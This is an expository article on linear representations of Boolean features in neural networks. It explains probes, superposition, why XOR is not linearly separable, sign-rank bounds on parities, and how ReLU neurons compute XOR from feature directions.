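# Linear representation of Boolean features in neural networks, and whether XOR must be computed nonlinearly

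## Boolean features, directions and what "linearly represented" means

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights learned in training, and produces a new list. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. At each layer, it has one such list for every token (a word or part of a word), called an *activation vector*. In large models, the vector has thousands of entries, and most individual entries have no meaning that a person could name.

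Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have had more success with directions than with single entries of the activation vector. When an input has some property, the activation vector often shifts in roughly the same direction, whatever else the text is about. The properties discussed here are *Boolean features*, which are either true (1) or false (0) of an input, such as "the text contains the word *not*". A feature's *feature direction* is the vector that the network adds when the feature is true. Much of what follows concerns the exclusive or of two features (XOR, written a⊕b), which is true when exactly one of a and b is true.

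### A network with three numbers

Take a toy network whose activation vector h = (h₁, h₂, h₃) has only three entries. Feature a is "the text contains the word *not*" and feature b is "the text mentions a city". When a is true the network adds (1, 0, 1), and when b is true it adds (0, 1, 1). There are four possible activations:

| a | b | activation vector h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
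| 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 2) |

A *linear readout* is a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant. With weights (1, 0, 0) and no constant, the readout is h₁, which equals a in all four rows. Likewise, h₂ equals b. Researchers don't know a real network's directions in advance, so they fit a readout to examples. They collect texts, label each one by whether the feature is present, record the activation vectors, and use a standard procedure to find the weights and constant that best separate the two groups. The fitted readout, usually with a threshold applied, is a *linear probe*. Fitting the probe does not change the network.

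The weights of a good readout need not match the feature's direction. Using a's own direction (1, 0, 1) as weights gives readings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 down the table, so a text that mentions a city but doesn't contain "not" gets half the reading of a text that contains "not" but doesn't mention a city. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls the vector that the network adds for a feature its representation vector, and the weights that read the feature its probe vector. The disturbance in the readings is *interference*, the inner product (multiply matching entries and sum) of one feature's probe vector with another feature's representation vector. This product is zero for the weights (1, 0, 0) and b's direction (0, 1, 1). Both features can be read perfectly even though their directions overlap.

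A stack of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so networks put a nonlinear step between them. The relevant one here is *ReLU*, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and applies ReLU to the result. An *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron) is a linear map, followed by a nonlinearity such as ReLU on each entry, and then a second linear map. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the *residual stream*. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write this as r⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ˡ⁾ + Δ⁽ˡ⁾, where Δ⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of layer l. A direction that an early layer writes therefore stays available to later layers, unless one of them adds a vector that cancels it.

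### More features than dimensions

Three numbers can also represent a third feature, c. If c has the direction (0, 0, 1), the readout h₃ − h₁ − h₂ returns it exactly. Any direction for a fourth feature, d, is a linear combination of the other three. If d has the direction (1, −1, 0), which is a's direction minus b's, then an input where only a is true and an input where only b and d are true both give the vector (1, 0, 1), and no readout, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart.

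If no input makes more than one of the four features true, that collision never happens, but interference still causes errors in a linear readout of a. Its reading on "d alone" has to equal its reading on "a alone" minus its reading on "b alone" plus its reading on "none". The correct readings miss this equality by 1, so at least one of the four must be wrong by at least 0.25. The weights (0.75, 0.25, 0.25) with constant −0.25 achieve this minimum, giving 0.75 for a alone and between −0.25 and 0.25 for the other cases. A single neuron, ReLU(1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.5h₃ − 1), gives exactly 1 when a alone is true and exactly 0 in the other four cases, because the ReLU turns negative values into 0.

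*Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. It is workable because of *sparsity*, which means that only a few features are true on any one input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress many features through a narrow layer and recover them. With five always-active features and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the researchers made the features sparser, the network began to store the others too, along overlapping directions. A linear network never did this, however sparse the features were.

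The number of features that fit in a vector of a given width depends on how they are decoded. Garg and colleagues consider m features of which at most k are nonzero at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a width of about k·log(m/k) is enough. If every feature must have a linear readout, the width has to grow nearly as k², so doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the required width. The width grows only logarithmically with m, so a vector of modest width can still hold a very large number of features.

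### Three claims behind one phrase

"The model linearly represents f" can mean at least three things, and a fair amount of confusion about XOR comes from running them together.

The weakest is *linear separability*: some linear readout plus a threshold classifies f correctly on every input considered. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, define it as follows. Let X be the set of inputs and h(x) the activation vector on input x. Then f is linearly separable if there is a vector of weights r such that

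r · h(x₀) < r · h(x₁) whenever f(x₀) = 0 and f(x₁) = 1.

Every input where f is true must read higher than every input where f is false. How much higher does not matter.

Next comes an *accurate linear readout*, where the reading itself has to be close to 0 or 1. Hänni and colleagues call features f₁, …, f_m ε-linearly represented if there are readout vectors r₁, …, r_m, each allowed a constant, such that

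|r_k · h(x) − f_k(x)| < ε for every feature k and every input x.

For any ε below ½, this implies separability, since a threshold at ½ sorts the inputs correctly. The converse is false, as Hänni and colleagues show with activations that fill a square, where x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, f₁ is true when x₁ is above zero, and f₂ is true when x₂ is. Both features are separable, but 0.001 counts as true and −0.001 as false, so no linear function can be within ε of 1 on every true input and within ε of 0 on every false one.

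This causes a problem when a later layer has to combine the features. The output of an MLP layer changes only slightly between 0.001 and −0.001, so no MLP layer can produce an accurate readout of "f₁ and f₂" from such inputs. Hänni and colleagues also claim that no MLP layer can make the conjunction even separable. That looks too strong, because ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is positive exactly when both features are true. If each readout is instead within ε of the truth, a single neuron that adds the two readouts, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU is within 2ε of the conjunction.

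Neither definition covers what the network does with f. The strongest claim is that *the model uses the direction*. Suppose the later layers of the toy network take only h₃ as input. A probe on h₁ classifies *a* perfectly, yet setting h₁ to zero does not change the output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a representation has formed, which a probe can test, from whether the model uses it, which requires an intervention. This means changing the activation vector and checking whether the output changes as it would if the feature had changed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise places a successful probe near the bottom of its scale of evidence and only interventions with a measured effect on behaviour at the upper end.

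Interventions can also be misread. A common one is steering, which adds a vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour towards some concept. Success doesn't show that the model stores the concept in that vector. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are named after, using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Across 950 concepts and four steering methods in one small model, Gemma-2-2B-IT, the concept's own dictionary features appeared among the top twenty at most 0.4% of the time. Some of those misses may have occurred because the dictionary lacked the right entry for the concept.

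Researchers who look for XORs in language models mostly test for separability. They count a feature as linearly represented if a probe classifies it accurately, because that is easy to measure, even if they would normally reserve the phrase for directions the model uses.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues made it popular. Lee and colleagues found five papers using the term up to the end of 2022, and 447 new ones in 2025.

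There is a good engineering reason to expect something of the kind. A layer typically begins with a weighted sum, so a neuron can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. Saurez and colleagues turn this into a theorem about transformers: if a linear part of the network, such as the final map to word predictions, reads a feature out, then the relevant information must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. The theorem assumes the linear reading, however, and an MLP layer is under no such constraint. In one of their experiments they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the usual linear output stage with an MLP. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations managed about 20%. The information was there, and the network was using it, with no good linear readout to be had. (Runs from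 other random starts did develop a linearly readable solution.)

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features that networks use have directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them do. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, and later evidence has strengthened both judgments. Beaglehole and colleagues, cited in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), extracted linear representations for more than 500 concepts from large models, which supports the weak form. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

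The best-known exceptions are features that need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders for groups of directions that form such features. They looked for features that no rotation can split into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models did calendar arithmetic, and found evidence that the models use the circles in the computation, which most probing results don't provide. Engels and colleagues describe the circles as linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, but nonlinear in the sense that this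 subspace has more than one dimension.

A circle also shows that a feature can be linearly separable even when no linear readout gives its value accurately. If the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle, the Boolean feature "the day is Wednesday" is linearly separable, because a straight line can cut off any one of the seven points from the rest. But the best linear readout of that feature in the plane of the circle is off by about 0.40 on some days, because Tuesday and Thursday are so close to Wednesday. Someone who probes only for "Wednesday" would report success and might never notice the circle.

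Other exceptions in the survey by Lee and colleagues include spirals for numbers, concentric shells for token position in an older type of network, and relations such as company to chief executive, for which researchers found no linear map where the two names rarely occur together in the training data. Lee and colleagues also object that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because a counterexample can always count as one of the features that "some" leaves out. They would rather researchers state the model, layer, feature and data for each claim, and how much average error it tolerates. This seems right, though average error is a looser standard than Hänni and colleagues' bound on every input, because a probe that fails on one text in a hundred can violate that bound and still have an acceptable average error.

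Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on which feature it is trained to detect. Lee and colleagues describe an example from Nanda and colleagues, who probed a model trained on games of Othello, a board game with black and white stones. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white did poorly, with 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A stone is white when either it belongs to the player about to move or Black is about to move, but not both. Colour is therefore the XOR of ownership and turn.

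In the toy network, too, no linear readout separates the cases where a⊕b is true from those where it is false, because the two pairs of activations share a midpoint. Yet probes on language models have found XORs of apparently unrelated features. If a and b each have a direction, does a⊕b automatically have one too? If a probe finds a⊕b, what operation in the network made it linearly readable?

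## Deciding which logical combinations a linear readout can give

A direction for a and a direction for b do not by themselves give a linear readout of a⊕b. The toy network's activation vector is (a, b, a + b). Its third entry is the sum of the first two, so any weighted sum of the entries plus a constant has the form c₀ + c₁a + c₂b for some numbers c₀, c₁ and c₂. We can therefore check whether a combination of a and b is linearly separable by sketching the four possible values of (a, b) as points in a plane.

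### The four-point test

Draw the four cases as the corners of a square, with a on one axis and b on the other. Mark the corners where the combination is true. If a straight line can put all the marked corners on one side and all the unmarked corners on the other, the combination is linearly separable. AND and OR both pass, with the same weights and different thresholds:

| a | b | a + b | AND: a + b > 1.5 | OR: a + b > 0.5 | a⊕b |
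|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*The XOR Problem*, a textbook chapter, uses these weights and reverses the signs to get NAND (true unless both features are true), so NAND is true when −a − b + 1.5 is positive.

The XOR column is true only when a + b has its middle value, so no single threshold on a + b can isolate it. To see that other weights do no better, suppose that w₁a + w₂b + c is above some threshold t exactly when a⊕b is true. The two true cases require

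w₂ + c > t and w₁ + c > t, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 2t.

The two false cases require

c ≤ t and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ t, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 2t.

The two conditions cannot both hold, so no such weights exist. On the drawing, the segment joining the two true corners crosses the segment joining the two false corners at (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of both. So for any choice of weights, the average reading over the true cases equals the average over the false cases.

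There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to mark the four corners. Two mark all the corners or none, and need no line. Eight mark one corner or three, and a line can always cut one corner off a square. The other six mark two corners. Four of these (a, b, "not a" and "not b") mark a whole side of the square, which a line can separate from the opposite side. The last two, XOR and its negation (XNOR, true when a and b agree), mark a diagonal, which no line can separate from the other two corners. So 14 of the 16 functions are linearly separable.

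### At most three cases out of four

A linear classifier can get at most three of the four XOR cases right. A classifier that computes OR gets three right, since OR differs from XOR only when both features are true. When the four cases are equally common, its accuracy is 75%, which experiments on XOR need as a baseline.

The baseline changes when the four cases are not equally common. A linear classifier can classify any three of them correctly, so its maximum accuracy on XOR is 100% minus the share of the rarest case. If a and b are independent and each is true of 5% of texts, both are true of only 0.25% of texts, and a probe that computes only OR will score 99.75% on XOR.

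A fitted probe may also score well below the best accuracy a linear readout can reach. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit probes, picks the weights that make the correct labels most probable. On the four XOR cases in equal numbers, it sets every weight to zero and gives each case a probability of one half. *The XOR Problem* includes a run of the older perceptron rule, which adjusts the weights after each mistake. In 100 passes over the four cases, the rule never completed a pass without an error, and it got all four wrong in each of the last ten passes. So a and b may still be readable when a probe scores 50% on XOR.

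Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) is the classic source for limits of this kind. Their perceptron computes simple yes/no functions of its inputs and compares a weighted sum of the results with a threshold. They proved that it can compute the parity of n inputs (true when an odd number of them are true) only if at least one of the simple functions depends on all n inputs. XOR is the case n = 2. *The XOR Problem* blames the book for a collapse in neural network funding that lasted into the 1980s, though how much of the decline it caused remains controversial. The theorem does not limit networks with more layers. McCulloch and Pitts had shown in the 1940s that networks of threshold neurons can compute any Boolean function.

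### When the reading itself has to be accurate

An accurate linear readout gets no help from a threshold, and by that stricter test even AND fails in the toy network.

Any function f of two Boolean features has exactly one expression of the form

f = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab,

where the last coefficient is c₃ = f(0,0) − f(0,1) − f(1,0) + f(1,1). A linear readout of the toy network has no ab term, so the same alternating sum of its four readings is always zero. If c₃ isn't zero for the function it is meant to return, the four errors have to make up the difference between them, and at least one error must be |c₃|/4 or larger. Spreading the error evenly over the four cases reaches this minimum.

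For AND, c₃ is 1. The best readout is (a + b)/2 − 0.25, which gives −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 in the four rows of the table. For XOR, c₃ is −2, so every linear readout is off by at least 0.5 on at least one input, and no linear readout has a smaller maximum error than one that always returns 0.5.

| Functions of a and b | How many | c₃ | Linearly separable | Smallest possible worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
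| always true, always false, a, b, not a, not b | 6 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| AND, OR, NAND and five others with one odd corner | 8 | 1 or −1 | yes | 0.25 |
| XOR and XNOR | 2 | 2 or −2 | no | 0.5 |

An error of 0.25 is harmless if a threshold comes next, but it is a problem for a later neuron that adds up many such readings. Ten ANDs with an error of 0.25 each can push the total off by 2.5, which is more than any one of them contributes when it is true.

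The coefficients for XOR give the identity

a⊕b = a + b − 2ab.

Linear readouts of a and b already supply everything in it except the product ab, which is the same thing as a AND b for 0/1 features. One more readable function is enough to supply the product, as long as that function contains some of it. If g = d₀ + d₁a + d₂b + d₃ab with d₃ not zero, then

ab = (g − d₀ − d₁a − d₂b)/d₃,

and readouts of a, b and g together give all 16 functions accurately. Any of the ten functions in the last two rows of the table can serve as g. If the network has an accurate readout of OR, for example, then a⊕b is 2·OR − a − b.

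This limits what we can infer from a successful XOR probe. A network might represent "the text contains *not* and mentions a city" along its own direction, perhaps because denials about places tend to be followed by particular continuations. A probe for a⊕b would then succeed even though the network never computed XOR as a separate feature.

The extra function doesn't have to be Boolean, either. Suppose the network has readouts of a, b and g, where g is a copy of a that weakens slightly when b is also true, reading 1 for a alone and 0.9 for a with b. Then g = a − 0.1ab, so ab = 10(a − g) and a⊕b = −19a + b + 20g. These large weights amplify errors. If each of the three readouts can be off by ε, the XOR reading can be off by 40ε, and a threshold at 0.5 is only guaranteed to work for ε below 1/80. With an accurate readout of AND in place of g, the XOR error is at most 4ε, and the threshold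 is guaranteed to work for ε below 1/8. Slight interactions between features can thus make XOR readable in principle, but only where other variation in the activations is small.

### Why OR minus AND does not give XOR for free

A common puzzle is why XOR isn't linearly separable when OR and AND are. XOR equals OR minus AND, as the table of cases confirms. Both OR and AND are linearly separable whenever a and b are 0/1 features with their own readouts, and subtracting one linear readout from another gives a linear readout.

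The answer is that OR and AND use the same direction, a + b, with different thresholds. The subtraction is correct for the values of OR and AND after thresholding, which are 0 or 1, but the linear readouts are the readings before thresholding. Subtracting those gives

(a + b − 0.5) − (a + b − 1.5) = 1

on every input. Choosing different weights for OR and AND doesn't help, because the difference still has the form c₀ + c₁a + c₂b, which the inequalities above rule out. To subtract the thresholded values, the network has to apply the thresholds first, which is a nonlinear step. (ReLU neurons can do this job.)

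A linear readout can give AND, OR and NOT, but it cannot give every Boolean function, even though all of them can be built from these three. Building a larger function means passing the result of one operation to the next, and the activations do not contain the result of a separable function. They contain only a reading that would become the result if something applied a threshold.

### Where the four-point picture breaks down

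The common claim that linear readouts of a and b also give AND and OR depends on each of the four combinations of truth values being a single point, or at least a small cluster. Hänni and colleagues give an example where the activations fill a square instead. Suppose the square is rescaled so that x₁ and x₂ are each spread uniformly between 0 and 1, with a true when x₁ is above 0.5 and b true when x₂ is. AND is then true in the top right quarter, which no line can separate from the rest of the square. For example, AND is false at (0.45, 1) and (1, 0.45) but true at their midpoint, (0.725, 0.725), and a linear readout cannot be higher at a midpoint than at both ends. The best diagonal cut, at x₁ + x₂ = 4/3, is right on about 92% of inputs.

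Borderline inputs again cause the problem. If the readings of a and b are always within ε of 0 or 1, their sum is at least 2 − 2ε when both features are true and at most 1 + 2ε otherwise. For ε below ¼ these ranges don't overlap, so AND is linearly separable. The same condition is enough for OR and the other functions whose output differs on just one of the four input combinations. Separability of a and b without this accuracy does not guarantee that AND is separable.

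Making the ANDs of features linearly separable can take far more dimensions than making the features themselves separable. *UPP$^{\text{cc}}$ is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) considers a large family of features, each true when a weighted sum of d whole numbers is above a threshold. A vector with d + 1 entries is enough to make every feature in the family separable. Making the AND of every pair separable takes at least e^(cd) dimensions for some constant c > 0, once d is large. This bound holds for every way of assigning vectors to inputs. The construction is a worst case that uses numbers whose range grows exponentially with d, so it is little evidence of how often a trained network would have this problem.

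The other assumption behind the picture is that the four cases form a square (or a parallelogram, as they do in the toy network's three dimensions). A network with nonlinear layers can move them. Suppose it sends the cases to these points in a plane:

| a | b | position | sum of the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |

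XOR is now separable, with a threshold of 0.75 on the sum, and a and b are still separable. AND and NAND are no longer separable, because the point for "both true" lies inside the triangle formed by the other three points, so no line can separate it from them.

Any placement of the four points in a plane leaves some function and its negation without a separating line. Either the points are the corners of a four-sided figure, whose diagonals cross, or one of them lies inside the triangle formed by the others. The 14 functions that are not constant form seven pairs of a function and its negation, and a suitable placement can make any one of these the inseparable pair. If three of the points lie on a line, more than one pair may be inseparable. A flat arrangement therefore gives at most 14 of the 16 functions, and making XOR separable makes some other pair inseparable. In three dimensions, the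 four points can form a tetrahedron. All 16 functions then have an exact linear readout, because a linear readout can take any four values at the corners of a tetrahedron. Adding the product ab as an extra entry, as in the identity above, arranges the points this way.

### More than two features

With n features there are 2ⁿ cases, which are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and the test is whether a flat surface can separate the true corners from the false ones. Separable functions quickly become rare. OEIS's *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists the exact counts up to n = 9:

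| Features | Boolean functions | Linearly separable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

No linear readout of the original features can compute the parity of two or more of them. If the values of all but two features are fixed, the parity of the whole set is either the XOR or the XNOR of the remaining two. Each setting of the fixed features gives a group of four cases, and a linear classifier gets at least one case in each group wrong. So if all cases are equally common, no linear readout scores above 75% on the parity of two or more features.

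Parity also needs products of every size. For three features,

a⊕b⊕c = a + b + c − 2ab − 2ac − 2bc + 4abc.

Applying a threshold to the readout does not remove the need for the last term, the product of all n features, as Minsky and Papert's argument shows. Suppose each activation entry is a polynomial in the features whose terms multiply at most k of them. Any linear readout then has the same form, and so does its average over every reordering of the n features. This average still classifies parity correctly, because reordering does not change parity. It depends only on the number of true features, t, so it is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. It must cross the threshold n times, once between each pair of consecutive values of t from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k must be at least n. Being able to read XORs of pairs linearly therefore does not guarantee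 being able to read XORs of triples.

### How many dimensions all the parities need

Suppose a network made the XOR of any two readable features readable, including XORs produced this way. Starting from n features, the parity of every subset would then become readable. There are 2ⁿ such parities, counting that of the empty subset, which is always false. This raises the question of whether a network has room for them all.

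The *sign-rank* of a list of functions is the number of dimensions needed to make them all separable at once. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (Bindua, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest d for which each function can be given a vector u and each input a vector v, both with d entries, so that the sign of u · v always matches the function's value on that input. In a network, v is the activation vector, u holds the probe's weights, and the probe's constant counts as one extra dimension. The network can compute v in any way, so a lower bound on sign-rank applies to any architecture.

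Forster proved in 2002 that the sign-rank of all parities of n features is at least 2^(n/2). The proof starts from a table of +1s and −1s with one row for each of the N = 2ⁿ parities and one column for each of the N inputs. Suppose each row has a d-dimensional vector u and each column a d-dimensional vector v, all of length 1, such that u · v always has the same sign as the table entry. Let D be the sum over all cells of the entry times u · v.

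Since every sign is right, D is the sum of the sizes of all the scores. By Forster's key lemma, which *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) also uses to prove the theorem, a change of coordinates can spread the vectors evenly over all d dimensions without changing any sign. (The vectors must be in general position, which a tiny adjustment ensures.) After this change and a rescaling to length 1, the squared scores in each column add up to N/d. No score is larger than 1 in size, so each score's size is at least its square, and D is at least N²/d.

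Any two different parities agree on exactly half the inputs, so the rows of the table are orthogonal. Multiplying a vector by the table therefore lengthens it by a factor of at most √N, which means D is at most N√N. Combining this with the lower limit on D gives N²/d ≤ N√N, so d ≥ √N = 2^(n/2).

An activation vector with 5,120 entries, a realistic width for a language model with around 13 billion parameters, gives 5,121 dimensions when the probe's constant is included. The bound is 2¹² = 4,096 dimensions for 24 features and about 5,793 for 25, so a vector of this width can make all parities separable for at most 24 features, far fewer than the thousands that researchers believe such models represent.

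The true maximum may be lower than 24, because Forster's bound can be lower than the number of dimensions needed. For three features the bound is about 2.8, but *Sharp Logarithmic-Product Bounds for List Replicability of Sign Matrices* (2026) finds that the exact sign-rank is 5. For four features the bound is 4, and the paper proves that at least 6 dimensions are necessary. When n is even, 3^(n/2) dimensions are enough. Two features take 3 dimensions, because the placement in a plane that made XOR separable above also kept a and b separable, and the probe's constant adds one dimension. More features can be split into pairs and the pairs' scores multiplied together, because the sign for a parity is the product of the signs for its parts. The same method with groups of three features, at 5 dimensions each, covers 15 features in 5⁵ = 3,125 dimensions. The maximum for a width of 5,120 is therefore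 from 15 to 24.

XORs of pairs can still be linearly readable. A vector that stores n features and a separate product for each pair has n(n + 1)/2 entries, and a linear readout of it gives every pairwise XOR exactly. For 100 features this takes 5,050 entries, which fit in a width of 5,120. The dimension bound counts only against the strongest form of the claim, in which XORs of XORs keep becoming readable without end.

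The bound of 2^(n/2) assumes that every combination of the n features can occur, but in practice few features are true at once. *Sharp Logarithmic-Product Bounds for List Replicability of Sign Matrices* applies Forster's theorem to part of the table, and if only M different inputs can occur, the bound becomes √M. With 1,000 features of which at most two are true at once, there are 500,501 possible inputs and the bound is only 708 dimensions. If three can be true at once, it rises to about 12,910, which is again too many for a width of 5,120.

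The bound also assumes probes that never make a mistake. Bindua and colleagues study a relaxed version that allows some errors. For any weighting of the inputs, each parity must have some probe that errs on at most a fraction ε of them. They show that n^(O(√n·log(1/ε))) dimensions are enough, which for large n is far below 2^(n/2). Their vectors contain the products of up to roughly √n·log(1/ε) features. The proof uses Alman and Williams's earlier result that polynomials built from such products can be chosen at random so that they agree with parity on any given input with probability at least 1 − ε. The formula leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives no figure for 24 features or for any particular model. Researchers measure probes by their accuracy on a sample of texts, so a model whose probes scored 99% on parities of a large number of features would not necessarily contradict Forster's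 theorem.

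## Building XOR from two feature directions with ReLU neurons

Linear readouts of a and b lack only the product ab, and more linear layers can't supply it. If one linear map turns the activation vector h into W₁h + c₁ and a second map acts on the result, the outcome is

W₂(W₁h + c₁) + c₂ = (W₂W₁)h + (W₂c₁ + c₂),

which is again a single linear map of h. If a and b enter h only through their own directions, a readout placed after any number of such layers still has the form c₀ + c₁a + c₂b.

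Applying a nonlinear function to each feature separately doesn't make XOR linearly readable either. Because a takes only two values, any function of a alone equals p + qa for some numbers p and q, and the same holds for b. So if a and b have separate directions at one layer and a linear probe reads a⊕b at a later layer, some nonlinear step between them must have acted on both features together.

### Circuits with two neurons and with one

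XOR is true when a and b differ, so it equals |a − b|. Two ReLU neurons can compute this, one for each sign of the difference:

| a | b | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Call this the difference circuit. The other standard design, the sum circuit, computes OR minus AND, this time with a nonlinear step before the subtraction. A single neuron gives AND, as ReLU(a + b − 1), and OR is ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1). Subtracting AND from OR leaves ReLU(a + b) − 2ReLU(a + b − 1):

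| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | ReLU(a + b) − 2ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

*Breaking Through*, a course chapter on multi-layer networks, builds the same circuit from threshold units, which output 0 or 1. One unit outputs 1 when a + b exceeds 0.5, another when a + b exceeds 1.5, and the network's output is the first unit's value minus the second's.

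The sum a + b is never negative, so ReLU(a + b) is simply a + b. In a transformer, the residual stream normally still carries a and b after the MLP layer, so that neuron is redundant and one neuron is enough:

| a | b | a + b (residual stream) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | a + b − 2ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

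The difference circuit also shrinks to one neuron this way, as a − b + 2ReLU(b − a).

Many neurons would work. A ReLU neuron's output includes an ab term whenever the neuron has nonzero weights on both features and its input is positive in at least one of the four cases and negative in at least one other. The coefficient of ab is the alternating sum of the four outputs. ReLU is linear except for a bend at zero, and when the bend falls between the cases, this sum is nonzero. With a and b still in the residual stream, any such neuron makes a⊕b linearly readable.

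### Why one neuron is not enough by itself

Suppose a readout receives only the output of one neuron, ReLU(w₁a + w₂b + t). A threshold on the readout is equivalent to one on the neuron's output. Because ReLU never decreases, that threshold either gives the same answer for every input or is equivalent to a threshold on w₁a + w₂b + t. Either way, the result is a linear classifier of a and b, and no linear classifier computes XOR. Without the carried sum, the minimum is therefore two neurons.

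The proof covers every activation function that never decreases, including threshold units. It does not cover GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU decreases to about −0.17 near x = −0.75, then increases. A single GELU neuron with input 0.625(a + b) − 1.5 returns about −0.100 when neither feature is true, −0.167 when one is, and −0.100 when both are. A readout with weight −15 and constant −1.5 maps these values to approximately 0, 1 and 0.

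### Connecting the neuron to feature directions

In a network, a and b are directions in a long vector, so the neuron has to read them from there and write its result back. Let u and v be the directions of a and b, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other, so that h = au + bv. Let z be a third direction of length 1, perpendicular to both and not yet in use. The neuron has

- input weights u + v,
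- bias −1,
- output vector −2z.

Its input is (u + v) · h − 1 = a + b − 1. After the layer adds the neuron's output to the residual stream, the activation vector is

h′ = au + bv − 2ReLU(a + b − 1)z,

and a readout with weights u + v + z returns a⊕b. With u, v and z as the three coordinate axes, the four cases move to (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −2). These points form a tetrahedron, so all 16 functions of a and b now have exact readouts, and the weights u and v still return a and b.

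The neuron could also write −(u + v) instead of using the spare direction. The weights u + v would then return a⊕b, but "both true" would map to (0, 0, 0), the same point as "neither true", so later layers could no longer distinguish the two cases.

Neither version writes XOR along a dedicated direction. To write XOR along a direction x, the layer needs both neurons of the sum circuit, with output vectors x for ReLU(a + b) and −2x for ReLU(a + b − 1).

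### Directions that overlap

Now let u and v have an inner product of 0.2 and leave the neuron as it is. The weights u + v read 1.2(a + b), because each feature adds 0.2 to the other's reading:

| a | b | neuron's input | neuron's output | XOR readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

A single active feature now leaks 0.2 through the ReLU. A later neuron that sums ten such outputs as if each were AND could receive 2 when every AND is false. A newly fitted probe would not reveal this problem, because the neuron's output is exactly 0.2a + 0.2b + ab, so the probe can subtract the leak and compute AND or XOR without error.

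Changing the bias to −1.2 stops the leak and gives outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1.2. The XOR readout is then always 1.2 times the correct value. The other remedy is to correct the reading vectors. The weights (u − 0.2v)/0.96 return a exactly, and the weights (v − 0.2u)/0.96 return b. Their sum is (u + v)/1.2, so for two features the two corrections differ only by a factor of 1.2.

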